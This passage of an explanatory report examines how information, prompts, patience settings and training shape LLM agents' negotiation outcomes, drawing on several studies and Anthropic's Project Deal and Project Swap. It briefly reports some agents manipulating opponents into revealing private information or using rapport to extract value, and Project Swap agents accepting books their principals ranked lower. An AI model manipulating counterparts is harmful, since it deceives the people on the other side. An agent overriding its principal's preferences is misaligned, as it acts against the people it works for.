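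Exact information can also help agents that would otherwise miss good trades. When two agents exchanged two kinds of goods, knowing the other side's exact values lowered the total gain for GPT-6 Sol, from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, but raised it for GPT-6 Luna, from 68.9% to 79.0%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 did better. GPT-6 Sol already found nearly all the gains when it had only a ranking of the other side's preferences, so exact values could add little beyond a better idea of how much to demand. With ten kinds of goods, where good trades are harder to find, nine of the ten models did better with exact values.

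An agent needs to know its own principal's limit but not the other side's, and a third party that knows both can sometimes make better use of them. Erdogan and colleagues asked another copy of the same model to act as a mediator and propose the trade with the largest total gain, which each side could accept or reject in private. All four models tested this way came close to the maximum gain when the mediator knew the exact values. When the same agents negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better knowing only the rankings than knowing the exact values.

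## How far can instructions and training change the outcome?

Most tournaments give every model the same prompt, so it is unclear whether the gaps between models would persist once each principal writes its own instructions. Some principals can also train a model further. Experiments suggest that instructions can change results about as much as the choice of model. Instructions that change an agent's whole strategy or the payoff it pursues have the largest effects, while making its tone tougher or friendlier has smaller ones.

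### One model, hundreds of prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The detailed figures here come from this 2025 version, which covers 180,098 negotiations and prompts from 278 people. According to Liang and Xu, the 2026 version covers 182,812 negotiations and prompts from 286 people.

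Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so differences between agents came from their prompts. Participants first practiced with the sale of a used lamp. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. After seeing their results, participants could revise their prompts, and 197 agents entered the final round. There they negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. Each agent met every other in both roles, so each had 392 negotiations per scenario.

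In the price scenarios, an agent's score was how much better the price was than its best alternative, such as an offer from a used furniture store. Agents scored zero if the negotiation failed. The contracts were worth up to 3,500 points to each side, and each side got 500 if there was no deal.

Among 197 prompts for one model, the best earned an average of $49.13 per chair negotiation and the worst $9.80. The extremes of so many prompts will naturally be far apart, so a fairer measure is the standard deviation, which was $4.59, or about a sixth of the average score. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, where five models shared one prompt, the standard deviation of the models' total shares was about a fifth of the average. By this rough comparison, changing the prompt produced nearly as much spread as changing the model.

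However, the competition's design made the prompts more influential. Each agent's instructions began by telling it to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behavior from the participant's advice. In pilot tests, this opening made agents follow the advice more closely. Adding a few sentences to an ordinary prompt would probably have less effect.

### What did warmth and dominance do?

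Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (assertiveness in pursuing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. To check the ratings, one of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts and largely agreed with GPT-4.5.

The table scales the published estimates to a difference of 50 points in warmth or dominance. "n.s." marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

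| Scenario | Average score | 50 points warmer, all negotiations | 50 points warmer, completed deals only | 50 points more dominant, all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37.34 | +$6.00 | −$6.00 | −$1.00 (n.s.) |
| Chair | $27.64 | +$3.00 | −$1.00 (n.s.) | +$3.00 |
| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | +26 (n.s.) |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | −17 (n.s.) |

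Warmer agents earned more overall because they closed more deals. In the two contract scenarios, the estimates imply that making a prompt 50 points warmer raised the deal rate by 10 to 12 percentage points. But warmer agents usually got less from the deals they closed.

Warm agents also created more joint value on average, because fewer of their negotiations failed. A completed employment contract was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides combined, while a failed negotiation left them with 1,000. Among completed contracts, warmth had no detectable effect on joint value, so there is no sign that warm agents were better at finding trades that helped both sides.

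Dominance had no detectable effect on the deal rate in any scenario. Vaccaro and colleagues describe dominant agents as especially effective at claiming value, but their figures support this only for the chair and, among completed deals, for the employment contract. A 50-point increase in dominance went with conversations about two messages longer, and long conversations often ended without a deal.

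A prompt can tell an agent to be both warm and self-interested. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) contrasts two participants' agents. One participant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to earn much. Another participant told "Therapist 2.0" to build rapport like a therapist, then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well at both closing deals and claiming value.

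Adding warmth to a prompt might not cause the same improvement, because participants chose their own styles, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have given better advice in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explain at most 1% of the variation in agents' earnings across negotiations.

The benefit of warmth may also be smaller with newer models. Average deal rates in the competition ranged from 63% to 75%, so a warm agent had many failures to prevent. Zhang and colleagues' test showed that GPT-4o-mini walks out unusually readily, while newer models usually close well over 90% of the deals that could benefit both sides. With so few failures to prevent, a warm agent could lose more by getting less from completed deals than it gains by closing more of them.

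In Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, also cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. That side may stay even when the other treats it coldly.

The 157 participants who entered both rounds wrote prompts that were, on average, less warm and more dominant in the second round, even though warmth had been associated with higher earnings in the first.

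The overall winner, NegoMate, relied on preparing before it negotiated. Its prompt told the agent to work out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. Newer models often reason this way unprompted, so the same advice might help them less. With another successful prompt, the agent manipulated its opponents into revealing private information.

### Does it matter who writes the prompt?

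*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) also held the model constant while different people wrote instructions for agents that bought or sold cars on their behalf. It compared the results with those of people bargaining directly in the same setting.

*Agentic Interactions* reports that results varied at least as much between agents as between people, even though the agents all used the same underlying model. The study matched each agent with different counterparts, which separates the effect of its instructions from the luck of meeting an easy opponent. The differences depended on who had written the prompts, and this mattered as much as the information or code that the agents shared, and often more.

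According to notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*, weak prompts set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, while good ones gave a rich set of instructions. A price limit prevents a losing deal but gives an agent no guidance on how to divide the surplus. Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals. Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) quotes their finding that people's individual types predicted this ability, which they see as a new source of inequality.

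Because the study used only one model, it cannot show whether a skilled writer with a weak model would beat an unskilled writer with a strong one.

### What happens when a principal changes the cost of delay?

A prompt can also change the payoff an agent tries to maximize, as it did through the discount factor in Liang and Xu's contract experiment. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 that expects to gain $1,000 in the next round should accept any offer that gives it more than $400 now.

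Of the factors that Liang and Xu analyzed, patience had by far the strongest influence on how the agents split the surplus, though it explained less than half of the variation. The agents responded to patience in the direction that theory predicts, but less strongly. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with 13% in equilibrium. When the seller was much less patient, the buyer got 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium. The buyer's share therefore differed by 31 points between the two cases, rather than the predicted 78. On a high-demand contract with a surplus of $2,161, 31 points is worth about $670.

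The split moved towards equality in these results, but they do not show which side caused the shift. The impatient agent may have held out for more than it should have, or the patient one may have failed to use its advantage. Impatience did shorten bargaining, from an average of 3.39 rounds when both sides had a factor of 0.9 to 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4.

Liang and Xu argue that a principal should treat the patience stated in its agent's prompt as a setting to choose, because the discount factor in the prompt need not match what a delay costs the firm. For example, a firm that wants a contract this week could still describe its agent as patient. Liang and Xu found that the best setting depends on the role and the model.

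This advice is limited because both agents in the experiment knew both factors, whereas a seller's agent normally cannot read the buyer's prompt. Writing 0.9 into that prompt may make the buyer's agent hold out longer, but it gives the seller no reason to concede sooner unless the buyer can convince it of this patience. Liang and Xu leave uncertainty about the other side's patience to future research. The 31-point difference also comes from changing both sides' factors, while a principal controls only its own.

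In another test, with 540 negotiations, they removed discounting from the prompts. Bargaining took longer, but the developers' models ranked in the same order by share of the surplus. Liang and Xu conclude that the language about discounting mainly affects how long bargaining takes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the strong effect of patience on the split, because both sides in the comparison negotiations had a discount factor of 0.9. Delay gave neither side much of an advantage there, so removing discounting could show little about the effect of unequal patience.

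### What happens without free text?

Liang and Xu had models bargain against copies of themselves. When the agents could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini and also rose with GPT-4o-mini, but it fell with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Liang and Xu infer that messages have a strategic effect, which depends on the model's developer.

However, GPT-5.2's split hardly changed, so the effect did not extend to all of OpenAI's models. Self-play shows only that messages can favor one role, not whether GPT-5-mini would gain by refusing to chat with a Gemini model. A principal can rarely make that choice alone, because both sides or the marketplace must accept the format.

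### Do instructions matter less than the model?

These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's results from Project Deal and the later Project Swap, but the experiments changed very different things. In Project Deal, Anthropic detected no benefit from aggressive instructions beyond the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. In Project Swap, it again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

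In Project Swap, agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better than others, according to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

| Experiment | What the instructions changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | Bargaining style, from a short interview | No detectable effect beyond asking prices |
| Project Swap | Toughness or cooperation | Slight advantage for tough agents |
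| Vaccaro and colleagues | The whole strategy | $9.80 to $49.13 per chair negotiation |
| Liang and Xu | The cost of delay to both sides | Buyer's share between 40% and 71% |

Style had the smallest effects. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone in much the same way, which may have reduced the differences between careful and careless principals. Vaccaro and colleagues' participants wrote a complete strategy and could test it before entering. Liang and Xu changed how much each agent would lose by waiting, so even an agent that wasn't trying to seem tough had a reason to change its offers.

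Project Deal fits this pattern better than its null result suggests. The aggressive sellers' instructions changed both the asking price and the tone. The change in price seems to have worked, but the change in tone had no detectable effect. Because people chose their own prices and tone, this evidence is suggestive at best.

The size of the model's effect depends just as much on which models an experiment compares. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.5 is a large step in capability, while replacing one flagship with another may change little. A claim that the model matters more than the prompt therefore holds only for the range of models and prompts tested. To settle the dispute more generally, researchers could give the same large set of prompts to several developers' models and have every combination of model and prompt negotiate with the others. That would also show whether a prompt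 that helps one model hurts another. Such differences are likely, because the additional software in Zhu and colleagues' PieArena changed the models' ranking.

### Training a model to bargain

Some methods improve an agent's bargaining without changing the model. Researchers can add examples of successful negotiations to its prompt, or give it feedback on how much its choices gained. The bargaining benchmark AgoraBench bases this feedback on utility, a measure of how good a result is for the agent. Bergemann and colleagues note that such feedback can help a model anticipate its opponent, but that the model's own strategic reasoning limits the improvement.

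Training goes further by adjusting the model's parameters. Bergemann and colleagues trained two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages.

They began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, in this case synthetic negotiations produced through self-play. This roughly doubled the models' surplus share but lowered their deal rates. Doubling the share still increases a model's overall share across all negotiations unless its deal rate falls by half or more. For example, a model that went from 20% of the surplus in 95% of negotiations to 40% in 75% would raise its overall share from 19% to 30%.

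The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model negotiated with a fixed, stronger opponent and received rewards for its results. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt the same case several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts earn rewards of 0, 2, 2 and 4, the average is 2, so training makes the moves in the last attempt more likely and those in the first less likely.

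Reinforcement learning reversed both effects of imitation, which had taught the models to hold out for good terms. Deal rates recovered, but the models lost some of the surplus share they had gained. Bergemann and colleagues trace the problem to the rewards, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a losing deal.

Imitation also made the models' shares more even across cheap and expensive items, including against opponents absent from their training. This suggests they learned to scale offers to an item's value instead of memorizing prices. For future training, Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for losing deals, a wider range of opponents, and rewards that train a model to stay within its limits before training it to maximize surplus.

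Liu, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) had more success with reinforcement learning. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, they trained a seller that negotiates with several buyers in separate private conversations. Each buyer has a hidden budget, and the seller has too few messages to bargain at length with everyone.

Suppose a seller with a cost of $40 receives these opening bids and can send 12 messages in total, with at most six to any buyer:

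| Buyer | Opening bid | Hidden budget | Largest possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | $70 | $30 |
| B | $55 | $80 | $40 |
| C | $50 | $100 | $60 |

A seller who concentrates on the highest bid can earn at most $30, but one who sends each buyer a few messages may discover that C, the lowest bidder, can pay the most. Liu and colleagues found that leading general-purpose models tended to make the mistake of concentrating on the highest current bid. They attribute this partly to earlier training that rewards models for being agreeable.

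One seller model was trained with a reward based on its profit and a penalty for proposing or accepting a price below cost. It learned to start with a high price and to probe buyers for signs of a larger budget. It earned substantially more than the leading models, both by bargaining better and by choosing richer buyers more consistently. It kept this advantage with buyers who had unfamiliar styles and different distributions of budgets.

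Bergemann and colleagues recommend the penalty among other changes, but it may not explain why the two studies' results differ. A seller with several buyers can also lose one and still make a sale, so holding out is less risky than with a single buyer.

Only the seller learned in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If the buyer agents were trained too, the two sides' improvements might largely cancel out, much as prices in Project Deal hardly changed when both sides had the stronger model. Training can still help both sides if it teaches them to find better partners or avoid failed deals.

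### Should developers set rules for negotiation?

Developers can also decide how far an agent should go for its principal. According to 凤凰网科技's summary of the October 2026 Financial Times report, people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said the company was asking law firms how lawyers serve their clients while also considering fair outcomes. Anthropic declined to comment.

Anthropic is reportedly studying norms for negotiations between models. It has to decide how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious the agent should be of the other side's agent, so that it protects the user without being excessively mistrustful. The company has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

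Such norms could narrow the differences that prompts now produce. If a developer trained its models to refuse certain tactics, a principal could not get around the refusal with a more aggressive prompt, though the other side might use a model without the same restrictions. According to 凤凰网科技, Vaccaro says capable agents could give professional bargaining skills to people who cannot afford a negotiator, but could widen existing inequalities if the users with the most resources get the strongest agents.

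In Project Swap, some cooperative agents accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that every participant would take a book home. Not every principal would approve of that, which is a reason to define the agent's mandate before it starts to bargain.
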